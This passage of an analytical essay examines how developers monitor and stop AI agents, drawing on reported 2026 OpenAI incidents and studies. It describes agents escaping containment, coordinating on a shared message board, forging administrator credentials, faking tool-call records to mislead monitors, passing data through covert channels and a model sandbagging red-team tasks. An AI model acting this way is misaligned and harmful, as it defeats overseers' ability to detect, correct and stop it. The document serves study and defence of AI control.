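Azarafrooz's figures come from the harder of two versions of the test. In the easier version, the monitor that read each session separately caught all 26 attacks. For the harder version, a second model rewrote the sessions this monitor had flagged until most of them passed, so its drop to 14 was largely built into the test. The full-log monitor's results are more informative because nobody tuned the rewriting against it. It fell from 23 attacks to 13, even though the whole log fit in the model's context window, while the monitor with a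 50-message memory fell only from 25 to 19. The exact differences mean little because the test used only 26 synthetic attacks and models from one company. For most attacks, a detection counted however late it came, so the scores do not measure how much harm the monitors would have prevented.

*Stateful Online Monitoring* gives the strongest evidence of the three for agents working together, because it covers agents doing parts of one project on separate accounts. The system's running cost is manageable because it compares each request with a limited number of groups instead of every past conversation, and calls the expensive reviewer only occasionally. Six people also tested the system by attacking it for two months. Their attacks showed that related activity could be scattered across neighbouring groups, and that old, ambiguous examples caused false alarms. The final design checks several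 groups for each request and removes duplicates.

The drop from more than 80% to about 66% is the main reason for caution. The larger test still had only 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Real traffic may contain far more, and the system's advantage over an ordinary monitor shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The system also works only when the parts of a project resemble one another enough to end up in the same groups.

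Choosing which messages a monitor keeps seems to matter more than keeping them all. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the latest ones, and keeping 50 chosen messages worked better than keeping a complete log. Keeping fewer messages also helps privacy, since the monitor can discard most of what customers write.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare enough. Take a developer with a million runs a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor that detects 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

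10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

About 1% of the alerts are true. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,010 alerts takes 168 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alert every ten days. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms a day, so developers should usually focus on reducing false positives.

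The monitors in these studies are much less precise than this one. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a million harmless conversations would produce 14,700 false alarms. At the 10% rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, they would produce 100,000. Such rates may be acceptable for a first filter that passes flagged conversations to a better monitor, but there would be too many for people to review, and blocking them all would turn away thousands of innocent customers.

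Grouping related alerts can reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose the million runs come from 100,000 accounts with ten runs each, and reviewers look only at accounts with at least three alerts in a day. There are 120 ways to choose three runs out of ten. If false alarms occur independently, the number of innocent accounts that reach three is about

100,000 × 120 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.012 a day,

or one every 12 weeks. If all ten harmful runs belong to one account, that account will almost certainly qualify. Reviewers would then get a single case with about ten linked runs instead of 1,010 separate alerts.

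In practice, false alarms are correlated. A company that tests its own software for weaknesses may trigger the monitor on almost every run, so many of the grouped cases will come from customers with unusual but legitimate work. Reviewers can settle such a case once and record the explanation, which is still much quicker than judging each run. But the explanation should apply only to the work it describes, or an attacker who takes over the account could use it to hide other activity.

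Grouping by account also fails if the ten harmful runs come from ten accounts, because each account then has only one alert. The developer would need to group alerts by credential, destination or content as well. Each extra way of grouping makes unrelated runs more likely to look connected, so the developer has to raise the thresholds to keep the number of cases manageable.

When alerts arrive in groups, reviewers have to work out whether the runs are really linked and what they achieve together, whereas for a single run they judge whether it broke a rule. They need a timeline, the delegation records and the shared credentials or files, as well as the flagged passages. Each case takes longer, and a mistake affects more people, since suspending a credential that 500 runs share also stops the harmless runs.

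## From an alert to a stopped run

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had an accurate alert and had seen the message board on Artifactory, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped if staff had responded the same way. After the July attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and set deadlines for raising alerts and acting on them.

### OpenAI's staged monitoring

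Suppose an agent in a training run tries to enter a server unrelated to its task. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, classifiers read the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it produces text) at every token. When a classifier finds something concerning, it passes the case to an automated investigator, which uses more computing power. The investigator examines the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, and can pass the case to a more powerful investigator. These systems look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

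OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule makes pausing the default. The staff who responded in June could not have called their alert false, so under the August rule they would have had to pause the run.

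Together the two deadlines allow an hour, plus the time the classifiers take to detect a problem. That is much less than the nearly 13 hours agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's infrastructure, but longer than some of their exchanges took. The agent that posted "GO" set a deadline of six minutes, so the action it triggered could have been over before anyone was paged.

Classifiers that read internal activity also have an advantage over monitors that read only the trajectory. Some July agents had learned to make their trajectories show a tool call other than the one they ran. Faking the record would not necessarily change the internal activity behind the real call, so a classifier might still detect the call. The investigators would be easier to mislead because they rely on the recorded actions.

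By late October the system had four automated layers, followed by human responders. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the automated layers as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. In August OpenAI extended the monitoring requirement to any tool use by Astra, a new model that it thought might have critical hacking ability. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

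### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute used to run the model. A developer that monitored all its inference would need about 120 units of compute for every 100 its agents used, and one that monitored a quarter of it would need about 105. OpenAI did not say what share of its inference it monitors, so its company-wide overhead is unknown. The overhead also varies substantially between workloads.

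Staging keeps this cost down. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable investigator uses half as much compute as the activity it examines. Running it on everything would add 50%. If classifiers cost 2% and pass on a tenth of the activity, the total is

2% + 0.10 × 50% = 7%.

The drawback is that the investigators never see what the classifiers miss. If the classifiers catch 90% of serious cases and the investigators correctly confirm 95% of those, the system as a whole catches

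0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

A better investigator could raise this to 90% at most. The classifiers should therefore forward cases readily, but every extra case adds work in the later stages.

### The claim that monitoring would have caught the July attack

OpenAI says that if its late-August monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first extracted confidential data there on July 11, so the page would have come by July 10. This claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and on the message board, and tens of thousands of runs gave the monitor many chances to flag a problem.

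But the monitor's developers already knew what had happened. During its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitor's recall (the share of bad cases it catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not say how much of that work went into the system behind the claim. If much of it did, the test partly measures how well the developers fitted the monitor to this incident.

A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor on a past incident, and each has only a 10% chance of catching it in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one version succeeds is

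1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The developer would probably find a version that worked, but that version would have only a 10% chance of catching the next incident. OpenAI's monitor is surely better than this, since its developers improved it deliberately instead of trying versions at random. But it is hard to tell how much better it is from an incident they used to improve it.

The claim also omits the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught the July agents on the first day, but staff would soon have stopped reading its alerts. Old recordings also cannot show how the agents would have behaved if some of them had been stopped, or if they had known about the monitor.

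In a prospective test, the developer finalizes the monitor and its thresholds, then counts its catches and false alarms on activity that nobody used to tune it. OpenAI's October account lists red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic alongside tests on recorded incidents, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds outside assessors. An unplanned prospective test had already taken place in September.

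### September 20: a prompt alert and a late stop

On September 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was practising a search task in training. OpenAI intended the model to have no live internet access and routed its traffic to a stored copy of the web. A gap in the network boundary's filtering let the model contact a public chatbot for help with a research question.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, gives the timings. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have stopped the run automatically, but it did not. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, so the whole episode lasted up to

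15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes.

An acknowledged alert has been seen but not necessarily assessed. If this alert had the highest priority, the 30-minute rule called for a pause by the 45-minute mark, but the run continued for about two hours after that. Perhaps the responders assumed that the automatic stop had worked. A developer can guard against that mistake by having the system check whether the model has stopped producing output and page staff again if it hasn't.

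The episode is good evidence that the monitor works, because OpenAI had it running before anyone knew about this gap. But it is only one case, and a report like this would not include an escape that the monitor missed. The response was much less reassuring, although a delay of 168 minutes would still have been short enough in July if staff had received a page a day early and acted on it.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had based its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false, though monitoring did catch the model. But detecting an escape does little good if the run continues, so the safety case also needed evidence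 that stopping the run would work.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded in August that prevention, detection and mitigation must be robust and independent of one another. On September 20, detection worked independently of prevention, since the monitor raised its alert after the network boundary had failed, but the automatic stop was not robust.

### The pause

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

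This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

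OpenAI did not continue training the model that reached the chatbot. It planned to start a fresh run with further alignment improvements. This is more expensive than repairing the network and continuing the run, but repairing the network does not change what the model has already learned. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had repaired Artifactory and restarted its evaluations with the same research model.

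### Control Room and the 35-second halt

On November 9, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research workload that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, explains how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When that job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because this software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

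The agent cannot prevent this halt by ignoring a message or protecting its own process, because it needs the model to choose each step. Control Room also fails closed, so if it breaks down or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it is working again. This protection covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. However, a fault in Control Room can halt a lot of legitimate work at once.

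Failing closed would not help if the order to stop never reached Control Room, because Control Room would be working normally and would let the job continue. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to detect a problem or decide what to do. Here are the September timings next to two hypothetical responses with Control Room, each starting from an alert at 15 minutes.

| Response | From alert to decision | From decision to halt | Total |
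|---|---|---|---|
| September 20 | About 2 hours 33 minutes until the manual stop | Included | About 2 hours 48 minutes |
| A person uses the full 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 46 minutes |
| The system stops the job automatically | None | 35 seconds | About 16 minutes |

Once the halt takes only 35 seconds, making it faster saves almost nothing compared with earlier detection or a quicker decision.

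Halting the model may also leave its programs running, because a program that an agent has started on another computer can continue without the model. In July, one agent complained on the message board that another agent's programs on Hugging Face's servers were holding up its work by writing to a shared location every few minutes. Control Room could have stopped both agents from issuing new commands, but someone would still have had to find and end the programs.

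### Stopping a group

To stop a group, a developer first has to decide which runs belong to it. The agents on the July board had many different tasks, so stopping every run of one task would have missed some of them. Stopping everything that used Artifactory would have halted a lot of unrelated work. Delegation records, shared credentials, storage logs and the statistical methods that link activity across runs can help narrow the search. When the danger is serious, it seems better to pause all the runs that might be involved and resume the harmless ones later.

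Stopping only the lead agents is unlikely to be enough. In July, the attack on Hugging Face continued into the next day after the agents leading it had stopped.

The developer must also revoke the group's credentials, or another agent may find and use them. In September, according to TechSpot, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a math task. Stopping that run would not have removed the token, and anyone could still have copied it.

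Revoking known credentials is not enough if agents can forge new ones. OpenAI had revoked the known credentials in early July, but on July 13 agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials and forged new ones with administrator rights. In such a case, the developer has to replace the signing key, which invalidates every credential signed with it. If the credentials belong to other companies, the developer can only warn the owners and wait for them to act.

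The developer has to save the logs for investigators before clearing the shared state. This state includes the files, messages and settings that later runs could find. It also includes scheduled jobs, because a job that an agent created can start new activity after every run has ended.

Even this would not have been enough in July. OpenAI had revoked the agents' credentials and replaced Artifactory with a clean copy, but agents were exchanging messages again within a day or so of the restart. The conditions that had produced the old board were still there: a service that every sandbox could reach, tasks that many agents could not solve, and a model that tended to look for help. Ending processes does not change these conditions, so the next set of agents can start exchanging messages again.

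After the attack, OpenAI also quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can start a new run of the model without access to them, whatever state the network is in.

### Who may restart a run

The decision to restart a run needs to meet a stricter standard than the decision to stop it, because restarting by mistake can bring back the danger, while an unnecessary stop wastes time. The July responders had fixed the problems they knew about, but their leaders had missed the significance of the message board, which other staff had seen in June.

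OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. A sensible rule would let any responder stop a run, but only someone who is not waiting for its results could approve a restart. That person should know which boundary failed, what has changed, and whether anyone has tested the change. In July, asking a few agents in separate sandboxes to try to pass a message might have revealed that they could still communicate through the rebuilt Artifactory.

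OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, and says it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even a short document would help with restarts if it listed the assumptions that the last incident disproved.

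### Automatic or human-approved shutdown

An automatic stop saves the time a person needs to decide, but it also halts harmless runs when the alert is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that an alert is true, *F* the cost of stopping a harmless run, *h* the harm that a real incident does per hour, and *t* the number of hours a person takes to decide. On average, waiting for a person costs *qht* and stopping at once costs (1 − *q*)*F*. Stopping automatically is therefore better when

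*q* > *F* / (*F* + *ht*).

Suppose a false stop costs $20,000 in lost work and a real incident does $100,000 of harm an hour. If staff take half an hour to decide whether to stop a run, stopping it automatically is worthwhile when more than about 29% of alerts are true. If they take two and a half hours, as they did in September, the threshold falls to about 7%. Slow human review is therefore a reason to automate stops even when the monitor is mediocre.

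The formula assumes that the person eventually decides correctly, but the June responders did not. It also treats harm as steady, but in July harm grew quickly once hundreds of agents joined the attack. For both reasons, waiting is more harmful than the formula suggests. However, frequent false stops may lead staff to switch the mechanism off, and an abrupt halt can leave a task half finished, which matters more for a customer's payment than for a training exercise.

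Pausing a run automatically and letting a person decide whether to resume it can reduce the work lost to a false alarm. If the harness saves the run's state, a false alarm delays the run for the length of the review instead of ending it. Pausing works less well for large training runs, where the other machines may have to wait, and for tasks that depend on a live connection.

The best candidates for automatic stops are alerts with few innocent explanations. An alert for unusual scanning might come from a legitimate security test, so it makes sense to ask a person. A run that should be offline, however, has no legitimate reason to connect to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now stops a training job automatically when monitoring detects a successful connection of this kind. OpenAI's stated goal for other severe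 problems is a fully autonomous shutdown, but in August staff still made the decision.

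## Testing whether the controls hold

OpenAI learned on September 20 that its automatic stop was unreliable, after the stop failed to work on a model that had reached the internet. A rehearsal might have revealed the fault before any model escaped. Developers have to test each control alone, test the controls together, and test them with many agents working for a long time.

Controls that pass their own tests can still fail when they have to work together. Suppose a developer tests its monitor with staged escapes and its stopping mechanism with direct stop commands. Both can pass even if the monitor's alerts never reach the stopping mechanism. In an end-to-end test, the developer would stage an escape and check that the run ends. The developer can also switch off one control in a closed environment and see whether the next one catches what the first would have blocked.

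Tests of single agents miss what groups can do. In July, agents on the message board reached milestones that none could have reached alone, according to Greenblatt, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to run experiments. Short tests miss behavior that takes weeks to develop. An agent left the first note in Artifactory on May 12, and by May 26 information from such notes was helping agents reach the internet. A realistic test would therefore run many agents for weeks without resetting the services they share. It would also include tasks that agents can't complete honestly, since blocked tasks came before the incidents in both May and July. Such a test is expensive, so most developers will probably run it rarely and use cheaper tests in between.

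### Configuration checks, tripwires, staged attacks and rehearsals

A configuration check compares the actual settings with the intended ones, for example by trying connections that should fail. It is easy enough to repeat before every run. But it can't find an unknown flaw in a service that is set up as intended, which was the problem with Artifactory in July. It also can't detect settings that change after the check.

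A tripwire is a planted item, such as a fake password, that no legitimate task needs and that triggers an alert when used. Tripwires suit groups of agents especially well. For example, a developer can put a different fake password in each sandbox. If an agent in sandbox B uses the password from sandbox A, information has crossed between them, whatever route it took. However, tripwires detect only the use of items the developer thought to plant. Agents may never find the fake password, may recognise it as fake, or may pass on only other information.

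In a staged attack, which security engineers call red-teaming, people or AI agents try to defeat the controls. A monitor can be tested with made-up transcripts of misconduct, but one that catches these may still miss real misconduct that looks different. Staged attacks can find flaws that a configuration check would miss, but only if the attackers think of them and try hard. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If an AI attacker finds no flaws, it may therefore have held back.

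One safeguard is to plant known flaws and count how many the attackers find. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%, along with 30 real ones. If the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, there are about

30 / 0.6 = 50

real flaws in total, and 20 are still undiscovered. Real flaws are probably harder to find, so the true number may be higher. An agent that wanted to mislead the developer could also report the planted flaws and keep quiet about others.

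A developer can test its response to an alert by rehearsing a shutdown. It starts a harmless group of agents, triggers an alert and measures how long it takes for all of them to stop. OpenAI's 35-second limit for halting a model's output is a clear standard for this, but the developer should also time the human decision and check for programs that the agents left running. If staff know about the rehearsal in advance, it is easier than a real emergency. Even a surprise rehearsal does not show whether staff would stop an expensive training run on an ambiguous alert, as they failed to do in June.

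### OpenAI's October red-teaming

After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its training environment. In August it had said it was investing in automation to test these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks, but the gap the model used on September 20 was still open. The results of the new tests appeared on October 23.

According to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released, and an internal frontier model. They used hundreds of billions of tokens. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) lists their goals as reaching the live internet, crossing internal security boundaries and communicating between isolated environments. OpenAI told the agents to look for vulnerabilities and gave some of them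 source code and technical documentation.

The tests showed that agents could pass information between tasks that were meant to be isolated. In most of the tests, the researchers supplied the channel or the encoding method, so the results show only that agents can do this, not that they are inclined to. In another test, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest. This shows greater capability, but it is still weak evidence of inclination, because the researchers had asked the agents to communicate.

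OpenAI said most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. Slowness helps prevent leaks of large files, but a channel carrying one bit a second could still leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes.

Tests of a network boundary should measure the model's capability, because the boundary should hold whatever the model tries. Inclination matters more for estimating how often agents will test the boundary in ordinary work. The September escape is better evidence of inclination, since the model was doing a routine search task and nobody had asked it to probe the network, but one escape isn't enough to estimate a rate.

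The agents also found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave the training environment limited internet access. OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions, added monitoring and worked with outside open-source maintainers on fixes. Since so many services had flaws, it seems safer to assume the next one will too, and to remove any the work doesn't need.

### What a clean result proves

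Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials of a control and sees no breach. The true breach rate could still be above zero. If the chance of a breach in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001.

The developer can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. Over a million runs, that allows up to about

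1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 breaches.

After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 3/*n*. The developer would therefore need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one breach in a million runs.

Even the bound of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the test detects every breach. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. A test that relies on the same monitor as the live system is especially weak, because any breach the monitor misses is counted as a clean trial.

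The trials also have to be independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model that may share discoveries. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 groups of 100 agents, and any breach would have spread quickly through its group. The developer then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the breach rate is about 9.5% per group. In a million runs, or 10,000 groups, as many as 950 groups could have a breach.

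Adaptive agents weaken the bound further because their chance of success can rise over time. An agent that fails may leave a note that helps a later agent succeed. The July agents kept finding new routes when blocked, so a rate measured over the first few hours could have been far too low for the whole week. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary work.

A new model, a longer time limit, an extra tool or an impossible task can each raise the breach rate. Repairs usually lower it, but a patch can introduce a new flaw. After any of these changes, the earlier trials are evidence about the previous system. The number of tokens OpenAI used in October is hard to interpret partly for this reason. If each attempt took two million tokens, 200 billion tokens would be enough for 100,000 attempts. But OpenAI made repairs in response to what the agents found, and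 attempts by similar models working from the same documents are not independent.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

A developer needs a way to combine tests like these with other evidence to decide whether the work can go ahead. Safety cases are one way to do this, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that they are already common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats them as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy, but OpenAI's guidelines of September 28 apply the idea earlier, to frontier reinforcement learning. This makes sense for agents, since the escapes in July and September both happened before deployment.

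The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese business news report, describes them in detail. A safety case has to address three technical areas:

- alignment training, including a search for flawed tasks that reward cheating and for signs that the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test;
- containment, with several layers of security, continuing red-teaming and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter;
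- monitoring that catches a high share of known kinds of misconduct, with deadlines for responding to priority alerts.

Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The team behind the training run has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new finding, such as a vulnerability, might undermine the case, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing all affected training.

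The dissent report may be more useful than the vetoes. The leaders of the early July response missed the significance of the message board, so a veto would have helped only if someone had first explained the danger to them. A colleague whose job was to find flaws in the argument would have had a reason to ask about the message board. But that colleague works on the same team and may not want to delay its project. OpenAI also plans to consider safety in the performance reviews of senior leaders responsible for training runs, which could help if it rewards them for pausing.

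Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This rule would not have stopped the run on September 20, because a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. OpenAI therefore still needs its August rule, which makes pausing the default even after someone has seen the alert.

### A safety case for 200 agents

Suppose a developer wants 20 teams of ten agents to work on offline coding tasks for a week. The developer claims that if any agent reaches the internet or another team's sandboxes, the agent's whole team will stop within 20 minutes. This claim depends on four assumptions.

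| Assumption | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The teams have no usable route to the internet or to one another | Daily connection checks, a different fake password for each team, and staged attacks by groups of agents | A forbidden connection succeeds, or one team uses another's password |
| The monitor raises an alert within 15 minutes of a crossing | Staged crossings at times that staff do not know in advance | The monitor misses a staged crossing or reports it late |
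| The alert stops all ten agents and their programs within five minutes | End-to-end rehearsals while all 200 agents are working | An agent or program is still running after five minutes |
| The tests match the real work | The same model, tools, time limits and mix of tasks, including impossible ones | The developer changes any of these, or agents treat the tests differently from real work |

The claim is about what happens after a crossing, so it doesn't strictly depend on the first assumption. The developer still needs that assumption to hold, because an agent can do a lot of damage in 20 minutes and frequent crossings would give the other controls more chances to fail.

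The two assumptions behind OpenAI's safety case before September 20 correspond to the first two rows. Evidence for the third row might have shown that the automatic stop was faulty.

The developer should decide before the work begins, when nobody is yet waiting for the results, to pause after any defeating finding. The fourth assumption is the hardest to maintain in training because training changes the model. The developer would have to repeat the tests on later versions and pause if the results got worse.

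### Can safety engineering cope with advanced AI?

Critics object that safety engineering was built for systems with a clear boundary and behaviour that engineers can specify. An aircraft has a known set of parts, and its engineers can work out how each might fail. An advanced AI model, however, may acquire abilities its developer did not plan for, and agents can incorporate other systems into their own. OpenAI's network diagram showed Artifactory as a package repository, but in July the agents also used it as a message board, so a safety case based on the diagram would have missed that communication channel.

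OpenAI partly concedes this. It says safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can still help show decision-makers that AI is safe, but leave questions of method open. One reply to the objection is that a safety case can make a narrow claim about a stated setting. The claim about the 200 agents requires a list of what must not happen, a way to detect it and a stop mechanism that works, but not a full specification of the model's behaviour.

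This reply is convincing for claims that a developer can test directly, such as how quickly a group stops. It is much weaker for claims that a model will not try to escape or that a list of routes is complete. The October tests found routes OpenAI had not known about. For such claims, a safety case is useful mainly because it records the developer's assumptions, so that others can look for mistakes.

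### Scrutiny from outside

A developer that tests its own controls may overlook weaknesses or want good news, so outside reviewers are valuable if they have enough access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review by one reviewer from METR and one from Redwood Research, which began on July 21, just after the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know what share of agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring.

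The reviewers found gaps that could have let agents' actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, though 机器之心 notes that the reviewers have not verified the fixes. The review covered the system as it existed on July 21, so it does not show how well the monitoring introduced in August works.

On November 16, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would carry out longer assessments inside the company. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors can get access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible, depending on what an assessment needs.

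Apollo will examine four claims over four months with a team of six: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three concern whether models are inclined to subvert, which the October red-teaming mostly did not measure. The third is hard to establish because gaps in monitoring could hide attempts.

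METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring, which could show whether the repairs worked. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work.

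Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could matter a good deal, since staff may know about undocumented problems. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

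In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of that promise. The criticism seems fair, because an assessor who has to request each kind of material can miss something that an employee would come across by chance, and OpenAI's first selection of July trajectories contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

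Outside assessors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warn the company's oversight bodies that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety-case programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Their letter gives only their side of the dispute. If the firings have had this effect, assessors may learn less from interviews even if OpenAI provides every document they request.

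## Agents run by different organisations

A developer can inspect, test and stop its own agents, but usually not those of a supplier, a customer or a stranger. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum rules that bind any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules and use shared infrastructure, much as airlines and national air traffic controllers do. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure and no authority governs them all.

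### One purchasing agent in three settings

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy server hardware. At first the agent exchanges messages only with the company's own agents, one that reports what equipment is needed and one that checks the budget. The company can read every message, change any agent's permissions and cancel a mistaken order before anyone outside sees it.

The company then connects the agent to an online marketplace, where it negotiates with suppliers' agents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The supplier may already have set the hardware aside, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer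 could have prevented this by making the agent check its limit again before committing, but only the marketplace can give every buyer a cancellation period.

Finally, the agent finds another agent on the open internet offering the same servers at half the price. The company may not know who runs that agent, or even whether it is an AI. Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any such counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems, because it can build trust over many small deals and then cheat on a large one.

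| What the company wants to do | Own agents only | Marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know who runs the other agent | Yes | The marketplace vouches for it | Often impossible |
| Read the other agent's logs | Yes | Only what the rules require | No |
| Test the agents together | Yes | In joint exercises, if the rules provide for them | Only against invented counterparts |
| Undo a mistaken order | Yes | During a cancellation period or through a dispute | Only if the seller agrees or a court orders it |
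| Stop the other agent | Yes | The marketplace can suspend it | No, but the company can break off contact |

An organisation can enter a new setting without choosing to operate there, contrary to what Reid and colleagues say. In one of their own examples, agents from a company called Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within set limits, while the suppliers' side is still largely human. If a supplier handed its side to an agent, Walmart would be running part of a multi-agent system without having changed anything.

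Reid and colleagues see two options for a company whose agent works on the open internet. The company can restrict what the agent does, for example by letting it collect prices but leaving payment to a person. Or it can let the agent deal only with agents that prove they follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs identity registers, reputation systems and tool registries, which are not yet widely established. Until they are, restricting the agent seems the better choice for anything that involves money. Agents already face attacks on the open internet. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow.

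### What can replace direct control

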